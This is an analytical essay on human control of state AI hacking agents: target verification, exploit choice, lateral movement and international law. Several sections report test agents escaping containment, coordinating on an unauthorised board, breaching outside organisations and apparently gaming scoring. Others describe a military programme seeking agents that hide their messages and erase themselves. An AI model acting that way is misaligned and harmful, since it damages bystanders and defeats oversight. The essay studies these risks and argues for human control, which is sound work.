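The campaign group Article 36 helped to popularise the phrase "meaningful human control", which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to define. Being in the loop is not enough, because someone whose only task is to press a button when a light comes on controls almost nothing. They propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on them, so that it would behave differently if those reasons or facts were different. Software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from huskies failed this requirement. It got the answers right, but only because most of the wolves had been photographed in snow, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

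Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand its capabilities and possible effects. The same person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Control can fail even when everyone means well, for example when the programmers know the machine's limits but assume the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the machine.

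Neither condition requires a person to approve every attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that control does not always depend on a human decision shortly before each attack, but they also doubt that existing military targeting procedures are enough, because commanders may not understand the systems they release. Control also does not guarantee good conduct, since a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is both in control of the weapon and guilty.

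In the fictional case, the operation is meant to stop a military unit from directing its troops for two days. Suppose the agent recognises the command server by its encrypted traffic with military addresses. A contractor that delivers food to the same bases might produce similar traffic, and the agent could mistake the contractor's server for the command server. An analyst who works only from the agent's summary will repeat the mistake, while one who checks it against independent intelligence may catch it.

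The plan also fails the tracking condition in a less obvious way. To protect the firms' privacy, it forbids the agent to open their files. The agent can therefore learn that a machine exists and what it connects to, but not that the machine has to run payroll for several thousand people on Friday, which is the best reason to leave it alone. People can make up for this by finding out when the payroll runs and choosing other days. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account allows this remedy because it covers people and machines together and lets designers restrict the surroundings, as separate lanes would keep self-driving cars away from cyclists.

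The tracing condition is harder to satisfy. The minister has authority but probably does not know what the agent does when its route is blocked. The developers know that but have never heard of the data centre, and the operator sees only addresses. The commander could understand both the agent's weaknesses and the target, but only if the service teaches commanders about both. Secrecy adds to the difficulty, because a commander whom no outsider will ever name has little reason to expect legitimate anger from anyone. An internal inquiry with access to the records could partly replace that pressure.

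Nayak and colleagues turn these ideas into a score for state cyber operations. They rate each system from 0 to 1 on how well the state can understand, predict, override and later audit it, and on how much time the state has to intervene. The overall score is a weighted average that weights override most heavily, and the pass mark rises with the probability that the target is civilian. Stuxnet scores 0.44 and a hypothetical, well-governed defensive system scores 0.91. A wholly civilian target requires 0.98, so no system they examined passes for such a target.

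The weights and scores are the paper's own illustrations and deserve little confidence. Stuxnet's low score partly reflects how heavily the formula weights live intervention compared with limits people set beforehand. The underlying principle, that a state needs more control over an agent the more likely the agent's target is to be civilian, is more convincing.

### Dignity when the harm is an outage

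According to the dignity argument, allowing a machine to decide to kill someone wrongs that person, even if the machine chooses correctly. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told a meeting of states in 2016 that giving machines this decision reduces people to "zeros and ones". *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by a Swedish peace research institute and the ICRC, divides this objection into two. The first is that a weapon that fires when its sensor readings match a profile treats a human life as data. The second is that such a weapon removes the possibility that someone will show restraint or mercy that the law does not require.

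The objection to treating people as data hardly applies when an agent causes an outage at a payroll firm. The agent targets a server, and although a clerk may lose a day's work, nobody has decided whether the clerk lives. The objection applies more to spying, because an agent might choose whose mailbox to copy by matching people against a profile. Even then, the main wrong is reading the person's mail, which would be about as bad if an officer had chosen whose to read.

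The objection about mercy is stronger. An operator who discovers that the equipment also carries a helpline for abused women may leave it alone even though the service has no obligation to do so. In response to the idea of programming mercy into a weapon, Boulanin and colleagues argue that a machine taught to recognise a white flag would still lack a person's ability to adapt. Agents built on language models can probably interpret unforeseen situations better than the sensor-driven weapons Boulanin and colleagues had in mind. This weakens the practical side of the objection, but not the view that mercy matters because a person chose it.

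The dignity argument regains most of its force when people's lives depend on the system. Shutting down a hospital's records can delay treatment, and interfering with a water plant can leave a town without safe water, so people may die whom the attacker never selected. Boulanin and colleagues consider the concerns most acute for weapons aimed at people, but accept that they could extend to attacks on objects with people inside or nearby. Patients in a hospital whose network has failed are in much the same position. An official who accepts the risk to them has made a decision about their lives, but if an agent reaches the hospital through a shared network, the patients may bear that risk without anyone having considered it.

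### The case for letting the agent decide

Someone who cares only about results would keep a person in a decision only where that reduces harm. This can be a reason to leave the decision to the agent. A tired operator overlooks things, while software can check every machine on a network against a list of protected systems and apply the same threshold at any hour. It could also end an outage within seconds of the payroll firm's systems failing. If a person would take twenty minutes to notice the failure, requiring human control would harm the people it is meant to protect.

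There is little evidence that agents are more careful than human operators in live networks. Happe and colleagues report that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic compromised outside organisations' systems during evaluations of their hacking abilities. These were tests, and a service could impose tighter limits, but they are a reason not to assume that a persistent agent is careful. Consistency can also be a drawback, because a flaw in an agent can recur in every operation that uses it, while two human operators may make different mistakes and one may catch the other's. Services could compare agents with human teams on realistic copies of networks, though they would probably keep the results secret.

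Boulanin and colleagues note that armed forces may see a duty to reduce the risk to their own troops, but this reason rarely applies to cyber operators. The decision then weighs military advantage for the service against disruption for civilians. An agent can estimate how many people will be paid late, but it cannot settle how many late wages a two-day interruption in enemy communications justifies, because better data will not end a disagreement about values. Whoever decides how much disruption is acceptable should be open to challenge, as should whoever interprets the legal term "excessive".

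### The supervisor who absorbs the blame

Organisations can satisfy a demand for human control by putting someone in front of a screen without giving them real control. Suppose the agent in the fictional case disables a payroll machine while moving towards the server. An inquiry may conclude that the operator failed, because they were watching and had a way to halt the agent, even though the screen showed only an address and the agent acted within a few seconds. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". Like the crumple zone of a car, the operator absorbs the damage, but in this case the operator takes the blame and the technology and the organisation behind it are protected.

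Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that holding people responsible when they lacked the relevant control is morally wrong and may also fail in court. In their view, a pilot who relies on an automatic system should still check beforehand that it will allow the right action in an emergency, and shares responsibility if skipping the check leads to an accident. But the designers must make that check possible. If the operator did nothing wrong, responsibility goes back to whoever designed the system or the role.

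Boulanin and colleagues describe an opposite tendency, the "moral buffer", in which users shift responsibility to the machine in their own minds. Both can happen in one operation. If the commander feels that the agent chose the route, and the organisation finds that the operator allowed it, the commander, who could have changed the plan, feels no guilt and receives no blame.

A nominal supervisor can therefore be worse than open delegation within pre-set limits, since delegation makes whoever set the limits clearly responsible for them. Even so, an inattentive supervisor can sometimes stop a disaster, and a service may reasonably keep one for that reason. It should then treat the supervisor as a safety measure, not as the person who made the decision.

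### What makes a decision ethically reserved

Four features of a decision favour reserving it for a person: serious harm, irreversibility, contested values and harm to third parties. They do not count equally. A real prospect of death, injury or the loss of something people need to live is enough by itself, because the dignity argument applies almost as it does to weapons, and because a person should have consciously considered that risk before taking it.

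Irreversibility matters mainly in combination with the other ethical reasons. Deleting a temporary file is irreversible but trivial, while copying a clinic's patient records does permanent harm even if every machine keeps working. When nobody can undo a mistake, making a careful decision beforehand matters more than assigning blame afterwards.

A person should make any decision that involves contested values and more than trivial stakes, even if the agent's predictions are excellent. Values are contested when two well-informed people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about what to do. For example, they could agree on whether the server is online but disagree about whether to risk Friday's wages to keep it offline.

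Harm to third parties raises the standard for human approval because bystanders have no part in the dispute, no say in the operation and, unlike an adversary's military unit, little reason to expect to be a target. If they face more than a passing inconvenience, a person should specifically consider the harm to them rather than rely on a general approval of the operation.

In the fictional case, mapping the machines and their connections has none of these features to any great degree, so the agent can do it within bounds. Opening the payroll processor's files would be different, because nobody can undo the disclosure and the people in the files have no part in the conflict. The outage affects third parties and involves a contested trade-off, which is reason enough to leave it to the commander. If a clinic then moves onto the same equipment, the commander has to decide again.

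## Choosing the target

When the minister in the fictional case approved an outage of the command server, nobody knew which machine that was. People had already decided that the foreign unit was a proper adversary and chosen its server as the way to hinder it. An analyst still had to confirm that a particular machine in the data centre was that server. If the agent then came across a backup server, somebody would also have to decide whether the backup was a target. An agent can supply evidence for each of these decisions, but the case for letting it decide is different for each.

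Armed forces already divide the choice of target into stages. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes NATO's targeting process as a series of filters. Political leaders decide which kinds of target the alliance may consider. Intelligence staff find and describe candidates, and a quality check tests the evidence. Reviewers then decide whether each candidate is a lawful military objective, and the commander approves a ranked list. Whoever carries out the attack must establish with reasonable certainty that they are attacking the target on the list.

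Software already does parts of target selection. Israel's Habsora system reportedly checks, for example, that a flagged phone number is at a particular address before it suggests a target. Sari finds no system that automates the entire process, but notes that some tools leave the person little to do except confirm. An agent that presents one candidate with one summary has come close to choosing the target, even if an officer approves it.

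### Who is responsible

An intelligence service can choose to read a foreign ministry's mail simply because the ministry is of interest. When a state acts in response to something, for instance by disabling the servers of a group that has attacked its hospitals, it needs to know who was responsible. An agent can do much of the groundwork, such as comparing malicious code with earlier samples and setting out the evidence for and against each suspect, but the result is an estimate. An official still has to decide whether the estimate is good enough to act on and how much harm a mistake could do. Lawyers generally hold that a state taking countermeasures against another does so at its own risk, so an honest mistake about who was responsible is a poor defence.

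A rule can also determine whether a group may be targeted when evidence is missing. A US presidential memorandum of August 2026 set up a programme that lets authorised companies, under federal supervision, spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups. According to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, a group qualifies as a target unless it is an institutional part of a foreign government or operates wholly under the direction of one. A group is presumed to have no link to a government unless the intelligence agencies produce clear evidence of one.

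The presumption has a practical purpose, since agencies can rarely prove that a gang has no state behind it. But the hard cases are groups that take occasional orders from a government, and the rule treats them as independent when evidence of a link is lacking. An AI agent could apply it in seconds by searching the files, finding no link and clearing the target. That would not settle whether anyone had looked hard enough, or whether the government could accept the consequences if the gang turned out to have a state sponsor. The memorandum forbids operations likely to kill or seriously injure people, which limits the harm from a mistake without making one less likely. Just Security points out that nothing in the memorandum excludes AI agents.

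### What verification requires

Under Article 57, attackers in an armed conflict have to check, as far as is feasible, that a target is military. Sari divides this duty of target verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing how reliable it is, deciding whether the object legally qualifies, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was assessed. Sari calls the last task individuation.

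The duty applies to the particular object being attacked. An attacker who knows that rocket launchers are military objectives still has to establish whether the vehicle on the screen is a launcher or a lorry. When an international tribunal tried Pavle Strugar over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, a general claim that enemy forces might have been inside the walls did not help the defence, because the judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none.

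The duty also continues until the attack begins. Denmark's and Norway's military manuals both state that putting something on an approved list does not fulfil the duty. Britain's manual tells forces to keep reviewing their lists, because a headquarters may stop being a military objective once the formation moves out.

States disagree about how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not lawful, while France and Spain want reasonable certainty. Britain treats a doubtful target as protected only if the doubt is substantial. Sari thinks the required certainty should not be fixed but should vary with the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. If a service uses an agent, the confidence score at which the agent accepts a match is therefore a legal choice, and an engineer should not make it alone.

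When a system finds its own targets, there is no particular object to verify at launch. Sari concludes that the duty to verify continues after launch and that the system has to carry out part of it. The size of that part varies. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that circles an area and dives on radars, compares each signal it detects with a library of hostile air defences. The signal is what makes the object a target, so the machine has little to judge. Sari contrasts this with a weapon modelled on Israel's SPICE-250 bomb and sent to find several kinds of military vehicle. It has to recognise them by learned visual features that are only a proxy for the legal category, rank them, and track the chosen one until impact.

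Other duties, such as weighing civilian harm against military advantage, also have to wait until the target is known. Sari sees three ways for the system to comply. It can send its findings to a person and wait, which takes time. It can make the assessment itself, though almost everyone agrees that current AI lacks the judgment for this. Or it can break off whenever civilians might suffer, which makes it much less useful. A hacking agent probably loses less by breaking off than a missile does, because the agent can often try again the next day.

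The ICRC disagrees about the timing. In guidance issued in 2026, which Sari discusses at length, it reasons that if only people may judge an attack's lawfulness, they must do so when they activate the system, for every strike it might make anywhere in its area and for as long as it runs. Sari argues that this requires people to judge objects nobody has yet seen. Taken strictly, the ICRC's position would make every autonomous weapon illegal, which the ICRC does not claim. Sari would instead drop the premise that only people may judge lawfulness, and let a machine make some of the legal judgments if it can make them well enough.

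This is a strong reply to the claim that people can finish verification in advance, but a weaker one to the more modest claim that people may approve strikes in advance only where the instructions leave the machine nothing to interpret. The ICRC's proposed limits on target types, area and duration seem aimed at roughly that restriction. Sari also accepts that where people could feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine, the law requires them to do so, other things being equal. The two positions differ mainly when waiting for a person would destroy the military advantage. A cyber operator at a desk, whose agent can hold its position inside a network, will not often be able to argue that it would.

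Sari writes about weapons that cause physical damage, so the extension to hacking agents is an inference. It seems fair for operations that count as attacks, because the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* applies the same duty to cyber attacks. Article 57 doesn't cover peacetime operations, although a warrant that names a target creates its own obligation to reach the right one. The four tasks are still a sensible checklist for peacetime operations.

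### Why servers are hard to verify

A server that relays military orders can have the same hardware and software as one that tracks parcels, but its use makes the first a military objective. From outside, an agent can often learn what software a machine runs and which addresses it communicates with, but the agent usually can't learn what the messages are for without reading them, which is already an intrusion.

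On shared equipment, it may be unclear what the target is. Suppose an analyst has verified that one of several servers running on the same physical machine belongs to the enemy. The verification covers only that server, but shutting down the physical machine would affect every customer on it. The fictional unit runs its own server, but the same problem arises with the network equipment it shares with the freight company and the payroll processor.

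Ownership records are also less useful than they seem. A unit that wants to stay hidden can rent through a front company or a reseller, or take over somebody else's machine. The registered owner may then be a clinic that doesn't know it is hosting anyone. The hosting company may also give the unit's old address to a new customer overnight, which would make the identification wrong without changing the agent's instructions.

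A defender who guesses what an agent is looking for can also make a worthless machine, or a civilian one, look like the target. The US Army intends to use decoys to lure attackers away from its "crown jewels" and exhaust their computing budgets, as The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* reports.

Denmark's manual has a useful rule that intelligence on a target should include several types of information, preferably independent of each other. Ten scans by the same agent count as one type, and an intercepted message or a human source would add another. Every probe may alert the adversary, and a commander can properly consider that risk when deciding what is feasible. But the risk doesn't justify skipping checks that never touch the target, such as asking another agency what it knows about the machine.

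### Named, listed and described targets

People can tell an agent what to attack by naming one system, giving it a list, or describing what to look for. If they name a system, they have already chosen the target, and the agent only has to confirm that it has reached the right one. The agent can still get this wrong if the recorded details are out of date or match more than one machine.

A target list gives the agent some choice over the order of attack and, if it need not attack everything, over which targets to hit. Where several objectives offer a similar military advantage, Article 57 requires the attacker to choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. Sari notes that people cannot fully meet this duty in advance if the system does the choosing. Lists also tend to grow, and an analyst who can check five servers properly in an afternoon can at most glance at each of five hundred.

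When people give an agent a description of its targets, such as "any server carrying the unit's traffic", they choose a category and the agent decides which systems belong to it. Nobody knows beforehand how many systems that will be. The draft text before the UN talks on autonomous weapons in June 2026 does not treat a system as an autonomous weapon if people determine the "specific target or group of targets". An agent given a name or a fixed list would fall outside that definition, but one working from a description would be selecting targets itself.

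Some target descriptions need much more interpretation than others, though. The one in Stuxnet was so specific to the equipment its makers wanted to damage that the malware had almost nothing to interpret. A description like "servers important to enemy logistics" would require the agent to make a judgment about the war. Before using any description, a service can test it on systems it already knows to be civilian and count the matches. In the fictional case, such a test could expose the confusion with the food contractor's server.

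It is often best to let the agent search for targets that fit a description but attack only those that people have named. The agent reports what it finds, people examine the candidates, and the ones they approve become named targets. The fictional plan works this way. Because the agent must be able to report back, this arrangement doesn't work on a network cut off from the outside world unless someone names the targets before the agent goes in.

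### ECHOTRIBBLE

The US Army has been looking for an agent that would work with far less contact with its operators. On 19 October 2026 Sam Biddle of The Intercept reported on documents about a programme codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, which Army Cyber Command runs with a defence non-profit in Augusta, Georgia. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) describes the documents in detail. In July the Army publicly invited companies to propose a tool that could navigate infrastructure on its own and identify and neutralise threats or targets. On its project page, the non-profit specifies that the agent "must operate with minimal human oversight", including on isolated networks.

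In a question-and-answer document, the Army told contractors that the programme is mainly for offensive missions, and that neutralising a target means disabling it, permanently or temporarily, or deleting it. Operators can set initial triggers that determine what the agent attacks and where. The agent is to report back as little as possible, hide any messages it must send, and erase itself afterwards. In a scenario that vendors saw at a June event, an agent on one laptop finds other possible targets on the same network by itself and prepares copies of itself for three other kinds of device.

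How much a person decides under this scheme depends on what counts as a trigger. If the trigger is the serial number of one machine, a person has chosen the target, but if it is a type of software, the agent chooses whichever machines run it. The vendor scenario suggests the broader kind of trigger, though a slide for prospective contractors is weak evidence of what the Army will finally allow. The demand for minimal reporting is at least as important as the famous phrase about oversight, because an agent that stays silent cannot refer a doubtful identification to anyone. It has to judge for itself or break off, and the published accounts do not establish which the Army wants.

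Other claims about ECHOTRIBBLE come from reporters and critics. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* compares the agents to computer worms, and GeekWeek's *USA chce AI do cyberataków na wrogów* attributes the description of a program moving between devices to The Intercept's reading of the documents. Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, asked whether an agent might take down an American water utility because the adversary had installed its command system there. William Marcellino of RAND argued that a young marine knows enough about the world to sense that he shouldn't do something, and that publicly available AI does not. Both worries are reasonable for any such agent, but neither man had examined the tool itself.

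No working tool is publicly known. The Army received 65 proposals and narrowed them to five for an assessment in early October. KultureGeek's *ECHOTRIBBLE* reports that the Army selected one candidate on 8 October for a future contract, but the other accounts do not confirm this. Army Cyber Command did not answer Biddle's questions about how it would prevent unintended damage.

Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the commander of Army Cyber Command, said on 12 October that all the work of the command's present agents had a human in the loop, and that the command would widen their autonomy as they proved themselves, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). His description is very different from the one in the ECHOTRIBBLE documents, but the two are compatible because he was talking about agents the Army has and the documents concern one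 it wants. Anyone judging the programme should ask which decisions about targets the Army plans to hand over, and what evidence it will require first.

### Agents that left their targets

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including an internal prototype, in an environment meant to contain them. Agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that these agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, and less to get the answers.

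Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They had a narrow task, and an outside company's systems looked useful for it. A state's agent that finds the backup server in the fictional case would have a similar reason to attack it, because a two-day outage achieves little if the unit can switch to a backup. OpenAI's supervision was also slow. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, but OpenAI worked out only on the 20th that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

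On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its own models had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April, and that malicious software from one model had run on 15 systems, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The company said people had misconfigured the tests, whereas OpenAI's agents got past barriers that people had put up. A cyber service could suffer either failure, and better behaviour by the agent might do little about human setup errors.

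These cases prove that agents can leave their assigned targets, but they are a poor guide to how often a state's agents would. The companies have not published a count of comparable tests in which nothing went wrong, so the rate is unknown. The agents were also trying to score points in an artificial exercise, whereas a service could rehearse a real mission on a copy of the network and use a different model under tighter limits. Eubank has said that none of the Army's agents has strayed, but they have worked in a sandbox and on the Army's own networks, with people checking them, a much easier setting than an adversary's data centre.

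Other differences make a state's agent look more dangerous than the ones in the tests. OpenAI was trying to keep its agents out of other people's systems, while a state would send its agent into them on purpose. Once inside the hosting company, the agent can easily reach the payroll processor. If the service has also told it to hide and report little, it might stray and do damage without its operators ever finding out.

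### What to reserve, supervise and delegate

People should decide which adversary the state acts against and whether the evidence of responsibility is strong enough. They should also approve every system on which the state intends to produce effects, either by name or on a list short enough for somebody to examine each entry. The agent can have more discretion in spying. If an official has approved a ministry as a target, the agent can reasonably choose among the ministry's machines, provided that people have excluded any that the ministry shares with outsiders.

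If the agent discovers a new system during an operation, it should not attack that system until a person approves it as a target. In the fictional case, the agent should report the backup server and leave it alone until the commander answers, even if the outage achieves less. Just Security's recommendation to limit agents to targets where the benefit clearly outweighs the risk supports the same caution, since no one has yet weighed the benefit and risk of attacking a newly discovered system.

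An operator can supervise the last check on a named target. Shortly before the outage, the agent compares the machine with the one the analyst confirmed and shows the operator the result and any changes since then. If everything still matches and the approval is recent, the service doesn't need to verify the target from scratch. If anything doesn't match, the agent should stop until the analyst has looked again.

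An agent can search, map, compare evidence and rule systems out. If it wrongly drops a target, its own side loses an opportunity, but if it wrongly adds one, it harms a stranger, so a service can let it remove targets without asking but not add them. An agent may add targets itself only in a wartime attack by description, on a network that people have already established to be purely military, with a short time limit and a feature that identifies targets as clearly as the radar signals the Harpy homes in on. Outside those conditions, an agent that cannot report back should have either a named target or no authority to cause effects.

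## Choosing exploits and moving to further systems

In the fictional case, people decide what to attack and an analyst confirms which machine is the command server before the agent starts moving toward it. At each machine along the way, the agent has to find a way in and then decide where to go next. It might make these choices hundreds of times in a week, often within seconds. A commander who had to approve every one would soon stop reading the requests, and would have nothing useful to add to most of them.

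Most exploit choices are technical. The agent matches a known flaw to a software version, or decides which of several tested tools to try first. A bad choice usually leads to a failed attempt, which wastes time and may alert the defender. A service can leave such choices to the agent by giving it a catalogue of tools and the conditions for using each one.

Someone has to make three nontechnical decisions about an exploit: whether to use a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about, whether the method may harm or expose people other than the target, and whether the operation is worth revealing a capability.

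### Flaws the maker does not know about

A zero-day is a software flaw that its maker has not yet learned of and so has had no days to fix. A service that uses one has a reason to keep it secret, but while it does, everyone who runs the same software remains exposed, including citizens of the service's own country.

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 showed the harm that keeping a software flaw secret can cause. The ransomware spread through a flaw in Windows, using an exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had reportedly held for years before an anonymous group published it. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack affected at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England. Microsoft had issued a fix two months before the attack, but many victims had not installed it. Earlier disclosure would have given them more time to do so, though it might not have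 protected all of them.

The United States makes these decisions through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. "Equities" means the competing interests of different agencies. An agency that finds a new flaw that is not publicly known must normally submit it to a board that includes the intelligence agencies, the Defense Department, and departments such as Commerce, State and Homeland Security. The board weighs the flaw's value for intelligence and operations against how widely people use the product and how likely an adversary is to find the flaw. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it must reconsider every year. Flaws covered by agreements with partners or tied to sensitive operations can bypass the ordinary review.

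GCHQ described Britain's version in 2018. The default is for the government to tell the maker about a flaw, so anyone who wants to keep it secret has to make the case. Technical experts from the intelligence agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), GCHQ's defensive arm, consider the flaw first and pass difficult cases to a more senior board.

Both procedures are government policy, not statute, so ignoring them would not in itself make an intrusion unlawful. But they do reserve a decision for several people with different interests. An agent could estimate how many machines run the software, but it probably would not know whether an allied service relies on the same flaw, because services restrict that knowledge. It also cannot settle how much public risk a source of intelligence is worth.

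The case for keeping a flaw secret depends partly on how soon somebody else will find it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND study of more than 200 exploits by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such flaws within a year. *Taking Stock* (2017), by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, put the figure at 15% to 20% for the widely used software it examined. The studies used different data, which may explain much of the gap, and both predate capable AI agents.

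Agents probably make it more likely that others will find the same flaw. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, reports that OpenAI's model found and exploited several zero-days that its predecessor had missed, some of them in widely deployed software. OpenAI reports that the model also found multiple flaws in a hardened operating system. If governments and criminals use the same few models, then when one agent finds a flaw, the others probably can too. This strengthens the case for disclosure, as does the fact that a service loses less by disclosing a flaw if its agent can soon find another. Fixing one flaw may achieve little in a badly written product that has many, but it is hard to know beforehand which products are like that.

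An agent can also find a zero-day during an operation. The American charter gives agencies five working days to respond to a proposed decision, but an agent could use the flaw within minutes. Even a decision to keep a flaw secret does not authorize using it against a particular machine. The agent should record the flaw, leave it unused and look for another way in. If there isn't one, a person with authority over such tools can decide whether to use it once against a named target, and the service should submit the flaw for review without waiting for the operation to end.

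The agent should also report zero-days it has no use for. If it is instructed to send almost nothing back to its operators and then erase itself, it may destroy the only record of a flaw in a product that millions of people use, and nobody will be able to warn the maker.

### Methods that harm or expose other people

When an operation counts as an attack, Article 57's duty to choose the means least harmful to civilians applies to the choice of exploit. Suppose two exploits would both take the fictional command server offline, but one of them sometimes crashes the network equipment that the payroll processor shares. The commander must use the other one if that is feasible. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* gives a similar example, in which malware intended for a closed military network might also reach civilian computers. The attacker must assess that risk and consider whether different malware would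 reduce it.

An agent can help with this duty by running each method many times on a copy of the target and recording how often the machine crashes. But the duty falls on whoever plans the attack, so a commander who lets the agent choose should first limit it to methods whose likely harm someone has considered. Telling the agent to pick the method most likely to succeed isn't enough, because the most reliable method may also put bystanders at the greatest risk.

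Some methods expose people without damaging anything at first. An exploit may leave a machine open to the next intruder, or it may work through something that many people trust. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by compromising a product or service that the target relies on. In the SolarWinds operation, which the United States attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service, about 18,000 customers received a compromised software update. The White House said in early 2021 that the intruders had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. Thousands of other organisations had to find out whether the intruders had done the same to them.

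The same concern applies in peacetime. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, a paper published by the Australian Army's research centre, recommends that states limit the spread and indiscriminate effects of autonomous tools where the law is uncertain. It treats such tools as instruments of the people who use them, and holds that legality depends mainly on the nature and extent of the effects. On that approach, a state gains no legal advantage by letting the agent choose the method.

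The agent can reasonably choose among methods that the service has tested, that act only on the system in question, and whose changes it can undo. A person should decide before the agent uses a method that spreads by itself, goes through a supplier or might disable shared equipment. A person should also decide if a failed attempt would probably crash the machine and nobody knows what depends on it.

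### Methods that give away a capability

A defender who captures a tool may be able to block it, recognise it in older intrusions, and reuse it against others. Losing a tool in one operation may therefore damage another. An operator, or an agent whose only goal is to reach the command server, has little reason to consider that damage and usually doesn't know which other operations depend on the tool. Someone who does know should decide whether to use it.

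Cheaper exploits may make this question less important. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a test in December 2026 in which a typical successful run by an OpenAI model against a hardened network cost $168. A service that can replace a tool for that price need not guard it as closely. Losing a tool could still be serious if it reveals who made it, or if agents built on the same model tend to write similar tools and a defender learns to recognise them.

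Whoever manages the tools can mark beforehand the ones whose loss the service has already accepted. The agent may use those, and must ask before using any other. It then needs no information about other operations, which a defender might recover from it.

### When the agent writes the exploit during the operation

A catalogue works only for tools that exist when the operation starts, and a test by AISI suggests that models can build others along the way. For this test, which it designed to be harder than its earlier ones, AISI built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, without planting any route through it. It gave the models only an objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research section. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older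 GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools.

AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and some of the network's protections, and no people were defending the network. The NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The test still shows that an agent may use tools that didn't exist when someone approved the operation, so nobody could have reviewed them at that point.

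An agent may also take a route its planners did not expect. AISI intended the models to break into the outer machines before reaching protected systems, but a configuration mistake let them skip that step. If a commander had required approval for entering the outer machines, the models could have reached the protected systems without asking for it. It is safer to require approval for entering the systems that matter and for using certain kinds of method than for steps along the expected route.

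A commander can approve an exploit before it is written by specifying what it may and may not do. The commander might allow code that runs only on the identified machine, cannot copy itself, changes nothing the service cannot restore, and uses no zero-day. Something other than the agent then has to check that the code meets those conditions, for instance by running it on a copy of the target under a separate monitoring program. Otherwise the commander is relying on the agent's own assessment of its code.

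Checking may add little time compared with the length of the operation. The median successful run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Five checks of half an hour each would have added about a sixth to the shorter run. Waiting would be riskier on a network with alert defenders, and some targets are too unusual to copy for testing. In those cases a person has to decide whether to run untested code on somebody's machine, and shouldn't assume the original approval covers it.

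### Each move selects a target again

Once the agent is inside one machine, it can often reach others through an organisation's connections to its suppliers, customers and branches. Moving on may take no more effort than opening the next machine on a list, but that machine may belong to someone else, be in another country and do a completely different job.

In the fictional case, one piece of network equipment might belong to the hosting company, the next machine might be a freight company's planning system that a contractor maintains from abroad, and a third might store payroll records. The analyst has confirmed only the command server, so verification has to start again for each of these.

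People chose the command server because a military unit uses it. The machines along the way usually have no military use, and the agent targets them only because they connect to a system that does. The commander therefore has to decide whether the service may use a third party's property to reach an adversary, and the adversary's importance is only one factor in that decision. A state that breaks into a clinic's computer to reach a barracks may find and expose patients' records even if its agent only passes through.

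Most moves within a single organisation do not raise this question again. If officials have approved spying on a foreign ministry, moving from one of its mail servers to another changes neither the owner nor the purpose. The service can let the agent make such moves under supervision, provided the second server belongs to the ministry and is not shared with another body, such as a school inspectorate.

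### Whether entry alone breaches sovereignty

Moving to a system in another country also raises a legal question. Schmitt (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, considers respect for sovereignty and the ban on coercive intervention the two rules of international law that cyber operations are most likely to violate. A state is responsible for what its military unit does with an autonomous tool, even if the unit did not anticipate the consequences, so the state cannot excuse itself by saying that the tool chose the route.

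Whether the route violates an obligation is much less settled. In a 2018 speech, Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, said Britain did not accept a specific sovereignty rule for cyber operations. On this view, entering a foreign machine cannot breach sovereignty. Schmitt found no other state that had publicly agreed by 2020, although the Pentagon's general counsel had expressed some sympathy for parts of the position. France, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic, Austria and Switzerland had taken the opposite view, which Schmitt considers more defensible.

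States that accept the rule can still disagree about whether entry alone violates it. In earlier work, Schmitt and Liis Vihul find a violation where an operation infringes another state's territorial integrity to a certain degree or interferes with inherently governmental functions. Quietly entering and leaving a company's server might not reach that degree. The African Union's 2024 common position has no such threshold and treats any unauthorised access by a state to infrastructure in another state's territory as unlawful. This approach is the simplest to apply, but it would make much ordinary espionage unlawful, and many governments that spy are unlikely to accept it.

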